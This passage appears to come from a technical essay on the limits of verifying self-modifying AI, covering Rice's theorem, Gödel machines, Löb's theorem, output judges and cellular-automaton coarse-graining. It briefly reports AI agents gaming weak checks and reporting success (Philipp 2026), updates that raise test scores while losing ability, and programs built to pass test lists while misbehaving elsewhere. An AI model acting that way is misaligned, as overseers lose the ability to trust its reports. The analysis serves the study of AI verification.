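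- Developers might hide the gate's code. This makes the troublesome program harder to write, but that program still exists.

They exempt gates that consult a person, because a person is not an algorithm. If Fox is right that no physical system can compute a function that Turing machines cannot, a person could not judge every case correctly either.

A time limit invalidates premise 3. If the gate tests each proposal by running it for *T* steps, the gate takes more than *T* steps, so a proposed program that tries to run the gate runs out of time and fails the test. If the list of proposals is finite, the gate can test them all and always make the right choice, as measured by the test.

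The test can still mislead over several rounds. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that trade slow successes for a smaller number of fast ones. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solves in time | Solves too late | Never solves | Test score | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
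| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the test score rises, even though the number of tasks the program can solve given unlimited time falls by half. The example involves no undecidability or attempt to deceive the gate. The loss is limited because any task solved within the allowed time is also solved eventually, so the last column can never fall below the test score. This limit does not apply to abilities that the test leaves out. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with more time, which would reveal the loss.

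### Whether safety survives the next change

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the stronger argument that an algorithm can certify the lasting safety of a self-modifying system only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. He no longer considers such a system "general".

He treats self-modification as an operator, a fixed computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and safety as a behavioural property. His theorem has three premises:

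1. The successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
2. A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its successor.
3. At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its safety status stays the same after the next change. Keeping the same status is a behavioural property by premise 1. Some programs have this property, such as the silent program, and others lack it, such as the safe program with an unsafe successor, so Rice's theorem applies.

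Premise 2 is strange, because a system that does nothing is usually safe. But the proof does not need it, only one program that keeps its status and one that does not. Premise 1 matters more, and it does not fit real systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model edits the text of the code, so two agents that behave the same but have different code can have successors that behave differently.

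The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's inference that no algorithm can determine whether a program *known* to be safe will have a safe successor. In his own example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and its successor runs forever on every input except 0. No successor is safe, so the answer for a safe program is always "no". The theorem is still true of this operator, because unsafe programs keep their status and safe ones lose it. Deciding whether a program keeps its status therefore amounts to deciding whether it is safe *now*, which the inference takes as known.

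The inference is correct for other operators. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs an even number on input 0, and the successor's output on any input *y* is the current program's output on *y* + 1. This operator satisfies all three premises. The silent program has a silent successor, and the program that outputs its own input is safe, but its successor outputs 1 on input 0 and is therefore unsafe.

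For any Turing machine M, there is a program that outputs 0 on input 0 and, on every other input, runs M and then outputs 0. This program is known to be safe, but its successor is safe if and only if M halts. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every program known to be safe, whether its successor is safe.

The same operator also gives a counterexample to his claim that only systems that have stopped changing can be certified. Start with the program that doubles its input:

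```
version 0   2y
version 1   2y + 2
version 2   2y + 4
version 3   2y + 6
```

The behaviour changes at every step, but version *t* outputs the even number 2*t* on input 0, so every version is safe.

The claim that a system cannot both keep changing and be certifiable therefore depends on inferring "this system cannot be certified" from "no method certifies every system". Gumbau Mezquita argues that an algorithm able to certify each version in a sequence would contradict his theorem unless the sequence had stopped changing. But the theorem is about all programs, and one sequence may include only a few of them, so an algorithm might certify every version in that sequence without contradicting the theorem.

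He partly accepts this later in the paper. He writes that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict self-modification to a small set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. A system restricted this way could go on changing indefinitely.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers certifying each new version separately. Checking takes time, so a new version that starts work immediately will run uncertified until the check finishes. He proposes that the system halt during the check, but developers could instead keep the old version running.

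### Supervisors and tests

Another proposal is to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. He credits Yampolskiy with informally identifying this "verifier regress" in 2017, and with the term "unverifiability", which means that proofs, software and intelligent agents cannot be fully checked.

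The argument assumes that a checker must be as powerful as what it checks, but a checker can often rely on evidence that someone else has produced. For example, finding the proof of the fifth busy beaver value required new ideas, but checking it is mechanical. The supervisor's code can also stay fixed, in which case the theorem about self-modification does not apply to it.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is more useful. Suppose a verifier looks only at a system's outputs on a finite list of inputs in each round, and approves the system whenever those outputs are all correct. Then some sequence of programs passes every round while misbehaving on every input not on the current list. The lists are fixed in advance, so each program can contain a copy of its round's list and behave correctly only on those inputs.

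This is a sound warning about relying on tests alone. It does not apply to a verifier that reads the code, which in this case would find an instruction to misbehave on all other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita claims that any verifier that finishes can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour, but anyone who reads the code of the doubling program knows that its output is even on every input. Reading the billions of numbers in a large neural network does not yet give such knowledge, so its developers depend much more on tests.

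### Building systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether its outputs are always acceptable. They conclude that developers should build systems that come with a proof of acceptability. If each component in a finite set has the desired property, and every permitted way of combining the components preserves it, then everything built from them has it too. Developers can therefore build infinitely many systems known to be acceptable.

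Melo and colleagues particularly emphasize halting. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. But a language model that generates text until it produces an end marker may run forever, as may an agent that calls the model in a loop. They propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, a checker can run it on every possible input. This works only in principle, because there are about 10^301 inputs of 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence. If inputs can have any length, no checker works for every system that always halts. Consider a program that, on input *n*, runs a Turing machine M for *n* steps and outputs "harm" if M has halted and "fine" if not. This program always halts, but it outputs "harm" for some input if and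 only if M halts. Checking whether it ever outputs "harm" would therefore settle whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M. Melo and colleagues' claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is therefore true only when the length of inputs is limited.

Their other proposal does not depend on forecasting. A second program, the judge, examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. If the model and the judge always halt, the judge accepts every output that gets through, whatever the model or the length of the input. For a self-improving system, the judge would have to be outside the code that the system can rewrite, like the fixed loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

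The guarantee depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also acknowledge that a judge of single outputs guarantees nothing about an agent that produces many outputs in a loop, because each action might be acceptable while the whole series is not. There must also be an acceptable default for every situation, and one may not exist for a system that controls a moving vehicle. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned with its intended goals, but does not make it aligned.

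### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite checking

Gumbau Mezquita objects that exhaustively checking a finite system is not enough, because the system may modify itself into a different finite system. He concludes that a guarantee must cover every finite configuration, and uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that no algorithm can provide one.

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order sentences can state that every object, or some object, has a certain property or stands in a certain relation to others. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with such properties and relations, for example the memory cells of a computer and the connections between them.

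The proof turns the run of a Turing machine M into a structure:

1. Let the objects stand for moments in time and positions on the tape. The relations record M's internal state, its position and the symbol in each cell at each moment.
2. Write a sentence stating that the first moment is M's starting configuration, that each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M has halted at some moment.
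3. If M halts, its complete run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, there is no such structure.

The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually confirm every case in which a machine never halts, and no algorithm can do that.

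Checking larger and larger structures does not help in general. The claim that the record-holding five-state machine never halts is false, but the smallest structure that refutes it has at least 47 million objects.

Used against finite checking, the theorem needs two further premises:

1. The guarantee must cover configurations of every size, without any upper limit.
2. One algorithm must handle every safety condition that first-order logic can express.

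Premise 1 is false for a system whose owners can limit its hardware, because an algorithm can then check each of its finitely many configurations. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking even one can be infeasible, since the problem is PSPACE-hard. He also claims that every method takes at least exponential time if P and PSPACE are different, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

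Premise 1 is more plausible for a system that can acquire more computers, since no one may know how large it will become. But premise 2 is still unnecessary, because developers need a proof only for their own system and safety condition, and such a proof can cover every size. For example, a ring of white cells of any size stays white forever under Rule 90, because each new cell is the sum of its two neighbors, which are both zero.

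## Questions that can be answered exactly

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern questions about all programs, with no time limit. If a forecaster sets a deadline, or asks only about a restricted class of processes, an exact answer is often possible, though finding it always takes some computation.

### Questions with a deadline

"Will the process reach a state of kind X within *t* steps?" always has a computable answer, because a forecaster can run the process for *t* steps and check. Program D from the halting proof, with a deadline added, shows how much computation the answer can require. Suppose a program B correctly determines, for any program, input and *t*, whether the program halts on that input within *t* steps. Given a program and *t*, D uses B to find out whether that program halts within *t* steps when its input is its own text and *t*. D then does the opposite.

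When D runs on its own text, a "yes" from B makes D loop, so "yes" is wrong. A "no" makes D stop immediately, so "no" is right only if D has already run for *t* steps. D does almost nothing except run B, so B needs about *t* steps to answer. This holds for every *t*, so no program can answer all deadline questions much faster than a simulation.

If the forecaster writes *t* in binary, simulating a program for *t* steps can take time exponential in the length of the question. Deciding whether a program outputs "yes" by step *t* is then complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps exponential in a fixed power of the input's length. Simulation solves it within that limit, and any problem in the class can be turned into a question of this kind with a deadline that takes few digits to write. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time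 method solves every problem in EXPTIME, so none answers every deadline question. This is proved, whereas the corresponding claim about machines with limited memory depends on a conjecture.

Faster hardware speeds up a forecast by a fixed factor. If a copy runs a thousand times faster than the original, forecasting the coming year takes about nine hours. If the original software already uses the fastest available machines, a copy can't run ahead of it this way. A "no" covers only the first *t* steps, and doubling *t* roughly doubles the work.

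### Limits on permitted actions

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a scan can determine whether a program contains the instruction that opens a network connection. If programs in the language cannot create new instructions while running, a program without that instruction will never open a connection, however complicated its behaviour. Rejecting every program that contains the instruction also excludes some harmless programs, such as one that never reaches the branch containing it.

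Scanning the first version of software that rewrites itself is not enough, so any limit has to apply when the software acts. The kernel of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices, can enforce such a limit. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-style kernel that can run an unknown program in a sandbox. They proved, without having to forecast what the program will do, that the kernel stays safe and the program changes no files except through access it inherited when it started. But the program can still write to the console, and the theorem puts no limit on what appears there until the next restart. This kind of sandbox therefore does not protect against harm from text that a person reads.

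### Invariants

Suppose a process starts at 7 and at every step adds an even number chosen by someone else. A forecaster who knows nothing about the choices cannot predict the value at step 10, but can be sure that it will never be 1,000,000, because the value is always odd. Oddness is an invariant here, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Invariants can give exact answers to some questions even when information is missing or the general forecasting problem is undecidable.

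Suppose a process starts at 1 and adds 4 at every step, except that it adds 2 at the step where a Turing machine M halts. The value leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 until M halts, and a remainder of 3 afterwards. No algorithm can determine for every M whether the remainder will ever be 3, but the value is odd whatever M does.

Some cellular automata conserve the total of their cells. In Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, a black cell (1) is a car that moves one place to the right if the cell there is empty:

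```
step 0   0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 1   0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
```

The number of cars in Rule 184 never changes. This is true of every row and every future step, but Moreira's *Universality and Decidability of Number-Conserving Cellular Automata* shows that checking it takes only one equation for each combination of cell values the rule can look at, which here means eight equations. Durand, Formenti and Róka (2018), in *Number conserving cellular automata*, give a check that works in any number of dimensions and runs in time proportional to the size of the automaton.

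Moreira also gives an algorithm that finds which numbers to assign to the states. In one of his examples, a rule has three states, and no way of numbering them 0, 1 and 2 gives a constant total, but numbering them 0, 3 and 1 does. The rule then describes particles, and when three are in one cell, one moves left, one moves right and one stays.

Knowing a conserved total may give no information about the computation. Moreira takes any one-dimensional automaton and replaces each cell with a pair, one holding the cell's number and the other its negative. Both halves follow the original rule, so every pair adds up to zero at every step. Applying this to Rule 110 gives an automaton whose total is always zero but which can still simulate any Turing machine.

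To show that X will never occur, someone has to find an invariant that excludes X. Some machines that never halt have no invariant that a computer could check, just as some have no proof in a given formal theory that they never halt. The proof of the fifth busy beaver value used sets of configurations as checkable invariants, but nobody has found such an invariant for the Antihydra.

### Quantities that rise or fall at every step

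As in progressive evolution, a whole number that rises at every step sets a deadline by which any single state must appear if it ever will, but it sets no deadline for a kind of state that exists at ever higher values. To guarantee a deadline, the measure must also rise by at least some fixed amount each step. A quantity that starts at 0 and grows by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 rises forever without reaching 1. One that grows by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 eventually passes every level, although it needs about 10^43 steps to pass 100. A forecaster who knows only that a quantity will keep rising by shrinking amounts cannot tell which case applies.

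A process must end if some whole number in it falls at every step and cannot go below zero. Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair with the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller. Starting from 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0. Each remainder is smaller than the one before, so we know without running the method that it halts for every pair of positive whole numbers.

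### Languages in which every program halts

A programming language can guarantee that every program halts, for example by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. A program may still take a very long time to finish, because the number of repetitions can be huge. Starting with 1 and replacing *x* by 2^*x* five times gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits.

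A language in which every program halts cannot contain its own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and an input, and outputs what that program would output. Suppose it did contain one, called I. Then it would also contain a program D that takes a text *x*, uses I to run program *x* on input *x*, and adds 1 to the result. D would halt on its own text and output some number *n*. I would also return *n* when running D on D's text, so D would output *n* + 1. Since *n* cannot equal *n* + 1, I cannot exist. Python does have an interpreter written in Python, but this causes no contradiction because the corresponding D runs forever on its own text.

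The argument requires a language in which a program can copy its input and use it twice. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) proves the result for simple instruction sequences that include a "duplicate" operation. Without free copying, the result can fail. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) reports that Brown and Palsberg built a self-interpreter for System Fω, a language with strict types in which every program halts. D breaks the type rules of System Fω because it would have to treat the same text both as a program and as that program's input.

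In the ordinary case, the program D also shows that some programs that always halt have no equivalent in the restricted language. An interpreter for that language, written in Python, can compute D, which always halts because every program in the language does. A self-modifying system written in the language could edit its own text, but could not run every program it might write unless it cut each run off after a set number of steps or relied on an outer loop in another language. Melo and colleagues' step counter for AI models is a similar restriction.

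### Checkers that may give no verdict

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is always right. It allows a *sound* checker, which never approves a program that lacks the property but may return "don't know" for one that has it. Every sound checker that always finishes fails to approve infinitely many programs that have the property. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them to the checker would make it decide the property, contradicting Rice's theorem.

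A tiny neural network shows how this works. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 2 and computes *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 1). Its output is *a* − *b*. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The checker keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

| Range of *x* | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | don't know |
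| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | don't know |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |

The output never exceeds 1. The first estimate is too wide because the checker treats *a* and *b* as if they could vary separately. Splitting the range narrows the estimates, and three of the pieces together cover every *x*.

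A standard network always halts, so the obstacle is the number of pieces. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs gives 2^100 pieces, or about 10^30, so practical tools have to be selective about what they split. Developers compare such tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

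### What a proof about a real program costs

When automatic checkers return no result, a person or an AI system can write a proof for a machine to check. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so it does not matter if the language model writing it makes things up.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents in this way for xv6. Their main theorem specifies what the whole computer can show on its console. For example, if the user types a command to print "hello world", the console can show only those words or one of a list of errors. It holds for every order in which eight processor cores and the devices might act, and for a power failure at any moment. It is a permanence result about a process with no fixed end, proved by showing that every step preserves a set of invariants.

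The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days, including the design of the proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The two researchers planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The theorem limits which outputs can appear but does not guarantee that any will, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. It does not rule out one process reading another's data. It also assumes that the proof checker and the hardware model are correct.

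Earlier proofs were shorter but took people years to write. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the seL4 kernel has about 165,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C. It also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so that a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

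Making proofs easier to produce does not help if they prove the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, and the prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. For most of the code, these conditions showed only that it had no run-time errors. Known-answer tests, tests against other software and human review of the specifications found defects that the prover could not detect. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

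### Adopting only changes with a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) applied the same principle to self-modification. A Gödel machine starts with a program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it may assume about its environment, and its utility, a formal measure of success. The second program searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program at a particular time will give higher utility than carrying on as before. When it finds one, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace everything, including the search for proofs.

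"Carrying on as before" includes finding a better program later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The benefit is real only if the axioms are also true of the machine and its surroundings.

The search tries short programs that write proofs. It runs in phases, and in phase *i* a program with probability *P* runs for 2^*i* × *P* steps. Longer programs have lower probabilities. If a program needs *f* steps to write a useful proof, the search finds that proof in at most a small multiple of *f*/*P* steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, because *P* does not depend on how hard the problem is, but the factor can be enormous. If the shortest useful program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 64, and needs 1,000 steps, then *P* is 1/2^120 and the search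 may take about 2^131 steps, or roughly 10^23 years at a billion steps a second. The machine can replace its search with a faster one, but it first has to find the proof for that change with the original search.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues showed that no gate accepts every real improvement and nothing else, and a Gödel machine misses some improvements to avoid accepting a bad change. Schmidhuber thinks Rice's theorem adds little to this limitation, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs and the machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

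For today's coding agents, the axioms are the larger obstacle. Proving that an edit is an improvement would require axioms about a language model and its users' future requests, and nobody can write those down. Even the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber co-authored, uses test scores instead of proofs.

### Whether a machine can trust its own proofs

Proof-gated change has a further difficulty when the new version will also rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that departs from a safe default action only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. To show that a successor with the same rule and the same theory will do no worse than the default, the agent has to prove in T that whatever the successor proves in T about its actions is true.

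Löb's theorem prevents an agent that reasons in a formal theory T from approving a successor on the grounds that whatever the successor proves in T is true. By the theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. Let φ be "pulling the red lever is at least as good as doing nothing". To trust its successor's future proof of φ, the agent would already need a proof of φ. The same holds for every other action the successor might consider, including terrible ones. If T is sound, it cannot prove that a terrible action is at least as good as doing nothing, so the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument.

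Adding the missing trust as an axiom would let T prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's result T would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what goes wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

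They describe two partial solutions:

- The agent can start with a strong theory and give each successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites the chain ends.
- There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory can prove that the next is right about claims of the form "for every step *t*, a condition that a computer can check holds up to step *t*". "The AI has not destroyed the world by step *t*" is their example. An agent can then approve successors indefinitely, but only on the basis of claims of this form.

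Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out finding a contradiction if it carries on unchanged. From a contradiction it could "prove" anything, and it might by luck adopt the best possible program. It therefore cannot prove that a proposed change is better than carrying on. Schmidhuber's example of a change that is easy to prove useful is doubling the speed of part of the search. A similar doubt applies here, because if the theory were inconsistent, a faster search might only reach a harmful change sooner.

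If a deadline limits the successor to proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, Löb's theorem no longer rules out trust in the successor, because T can in principle check every text up to that length. For any φ, either one of these texts proves φ, in which case T proves φ too, or T can confirm that none does. With 64 different symbols there are about 10^1806 texts, so checking them all directly is infeasible.

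Another approach is to leave some of the machine unchanged. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new version think but not act, possibly by restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. The old version then checks each proof itself, so it does not have to trust its successor's judgment in advance. But the part that does the checking can never be improved, and every action has to wait for it.

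## Forecasts that are approximate or hold on average

Many useful forecasts leave out the exact state of a process. An insurer can forecast the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. Similarly, even when there is no shortcut for predicting the exact state of a process, there may still be one for predicting a summary of the state, the behavior of most members of a family of similar processes, or the average over many runs.

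### Summaries that have a shortcut

Suppose each cell of an automaton carries a letter, a or b, and a digit, 0 or 1. The letters change by Rule 110, for which nobody knows a shortcut. The digits change by Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A forecaster who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily, because each run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step.

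Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, gave this example, in which the designer put the easy part in on purpose. They then searched for easy parts in the 256 elementary cellular automata. Their procedure, called coarse-graining, works like this:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a summary, which gives every possible block a colour.
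3. For every combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the automaton for *N* steps and find the new colour of the middle block. Nothing further away can affect it in that time.
4. Check whether the new colour depends only on the three old colours. If so, these colours define a new automaton, and one of its steps covers *N* steps of the original.

If the check succeeds, the new automaton predicts the summary exactly, for every starting row and any number of steps.

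Grouping cells into blocks can simplify a process such as Rule 146, which produces random-looking rows. Under this rule, a cell turns black if its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour were 001, 100 or 111, where 1 is black. The cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black.

Three neighbouring cells can all turn black only if the five cells they depend on were all black. The neighbourhoods of adjacent cells overlap by two cells, so the neighbourhood after 111 must begin with 11, and the only one on the list is 111 again. The neighbourhood after 100 must begin with 00, so it is 001. Nothing can follow 001, because no neighbourhood on the list begins with 01.

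A black block therefore requires nine black cells, or three black blocks, three steps earlier. The new automaton is Rule 128. In a random row of a million cells, the longest black run usually has about 20 cells, and it loses two per step. So after about ten steps, no three neighbouring cells are ever all black again, although the row still looks random.

### What coarse-graining loses

A summary always discards information, but Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish the case in which the discarded details make no difference in the long run. For example, Rule 146 has two pairs of six-cell blocks in which both members of a pair lead to the same rows after a few steps. Merging each pair reduces the number of colours from 64 to 62, but the new automaton is as complex as the old one.

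The summary also discards details that do affect the future. Two starting rows of Rule 146 may differ only within one block that is not all black in either row. The difference can spread without limit, but the two summaries stay identical. A summary can turn a complex automaton into a simple one only if it discards details of this kind.

Rule 110 is the hardest test because it is Turing-complete. Israeli and Goldenfeld also call it irreducible for this reason, but that conclusion requires further premises. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they report that merging blocks of 12 cells eliminates 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks. These mergers discard only details that make no difference later, so the result is as hard to forecast as Rule 110 itself.

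Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a summary that reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white. It uses blocks of five cells and colours a block black only if it is 01010. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so it can occur only in the starting row, and the summary is white from then on. The forecast is correct but gives almost no information, and they concede that it may look trivial.

A better example is a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Its design leaves some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that a cell keeps its present colour. Their computer search then found an invariant, a four-colour summary of two-cell blocks that never changes. The summary records three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest of the computation.

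### Rules that resist

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 automata. They failed on the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. They did not know whether a larger search would succeed on these.

There are about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to assign one of two colours to each possible block of seven cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided trying them all by colouring one block at a time and abandoning a partial colouring as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells and none with seven. More than half of the new ones lead to a rule that makes every cell the same colour, as with Rule 110. They still found no coarse-graining for the 16 rules, but nobody has proved that none exists.

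Zenil and colleagues object that this approach reveals very little about Rule 30, which is true so far. Their other objection, that nobody can be sure such predictions will hold for all starting rows and any number of steps, does not apply to exact coarse-grainings. With blocks of three cells, for example, checking all 512 combinations of nine cells proves that the forecast holds for every row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained with large enough blocks. In tests on thousands of random automata, the share of rules with at least one block that can never reappear approached 100% as block size increased. But such a block guarantees only the almost empty type of forecast.

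### Forecasts for most programs

Another way to forecast is to keep the exact question and accept failures in some cases. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) does this for Turing machines whose tape has a left end. If a machine tries to move past the end, it falls off and its run ends.

Their algorithm runs a machine until it halts, its head falls off the tape, or it repeats an internal state, in which case the algorithm gives no answer. A machine with *n* states must do one of these within about *n* steps, so the algorithm is fast. They proved that the share of machines it decides approaches 100% as *n* grows.

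The proof compares a randomly chosen machine to a walker who flips a coin before each step, because the machine is equally likely to move left or right whenever it enters a new state. Such a walker eventually falls off the end of the tape with probability 1, and a machine with more states has more time to fall off before it repeats a state.

The decided share approaches 100% slowly. By a rough calculation, the undecided share is 0.82 divided by the fourth root of *n*, the number of states. That is 26% for 100 states and 8% for 10,000, and it reaches 1% only at about 46 million.

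The proof of this result fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because a machine then cannot fall off. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that about 13.5% of large machines are easy to decide, because they have no instruction that leads to the halt state. When Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen wrote *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015), it was still unknown whether an algorithm could decide almost all machines of this kind.

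Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes the one-ended tape as an "anomaly stealing the result". He gives a similar example with SpaciousC++, an invented language in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half is all spaces and otherwise halts at once. Every C++ program has an equivalent in SpaciousC++, but almost all SpaciousC++ programs halt immediately. An algorithm that only checks for the spaces therefore decides almost every case, without making any interesting program easier to forecast.

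Bienvenu and colleagues rule out such tricks by considering only *optimal* languages. In an optimal language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. SpaciousC++ is not optimal, because it doubles the length of C++ programs. For an optimal language, the share of programs on which an algorithm fails, by giving a wrong answer or none, cannot shrink to zero. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity:

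1. Let *h* be the number of halting programs of up to *n* bits. Anyone who knows *n* and *h* can run all the programs of this length until *h* of them have halted, then print a string that none of them produced.
2. This string has a complexity of more than *n* bits, so no description of *h* can be much shorter than *n* bits.
3. An algorithm that fails on one program in 2^*d* would give *h* to within about 2^(*n* − *d*). Writing down the correction takes only about *n* − *d* bits, plus a few to specify *d*.
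4. So *d* cannot keep growing as *n* grows, and the share of failures stays above some positive number.

The theorem does not establish how large this number is, and it could be tiny. It also does not directly cover ordinary C++, which cannot store raw data densely enough. Valmari could not determine whether C++ meets a related condition that would give a similar result.

### Betting that a program will never halt

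A simple forecast is that a program that has already run for a long time will never halt. Calude and Stay prove in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that for any *k* we can compute a time *T* such that a program still running at *T* has a probability below 2^−*k* of halting later.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the probability also involves a randomly drawn time. Calude and Stay assume a distribution of running times in which late times are rare, and Valmari notes that the bound follows simply from the small weight of those late times. In their main example, *T* is only *k* steps plus a constant, however long the program is. Odds of a million to one would require about 20 steps plus the constant. A program that imitates the six-state machine with the longest known halting run would still be running then, although it eventually halts.

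They support the assumption with a theorem about halting times. A program's halting time is never much more complex than the program itself, but most very large numbers are much more complex, so a program that has already run for very long can halt at only a small share of the remaining times. The theorem shows that possible halting times are rare, but it doesn't show that few of the programs still running will halt. If ten programs are still running and all of them will halt, they will do so at no more than ten of infinitely many times.

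Bienvenu and colleagues proved that, for an optimal language, the share of these bets that are wrong cannot shrink to zero as programs get longer, whatever computable waiting time a forecaster chooses for each program length.

Calude and Stay also warn against using their method to test conjectures. On one natural machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, and the waiting time in their theorem on halting times would exceed 10^2097 steps. The waiting time depends on the machine, and someone could design one to make it very short.

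### An evolutionary process with a provable average

For some evolutionary processes, mathematicians can calculate the average running time. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string of *n* bits, which is random at the start, and repeats two steps:

1. Copy the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/*n*.
2. Replace the original with the copy if the copy has at least as many 1s.

If *i* zeros are left, the chance of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else is *i* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). This is at least *i*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most *en*/*i* steps. Adding these bounds for *i* from 1 to *n* gives a total of at most *en*(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*), which is close to *en* ln *n* for large *n*.

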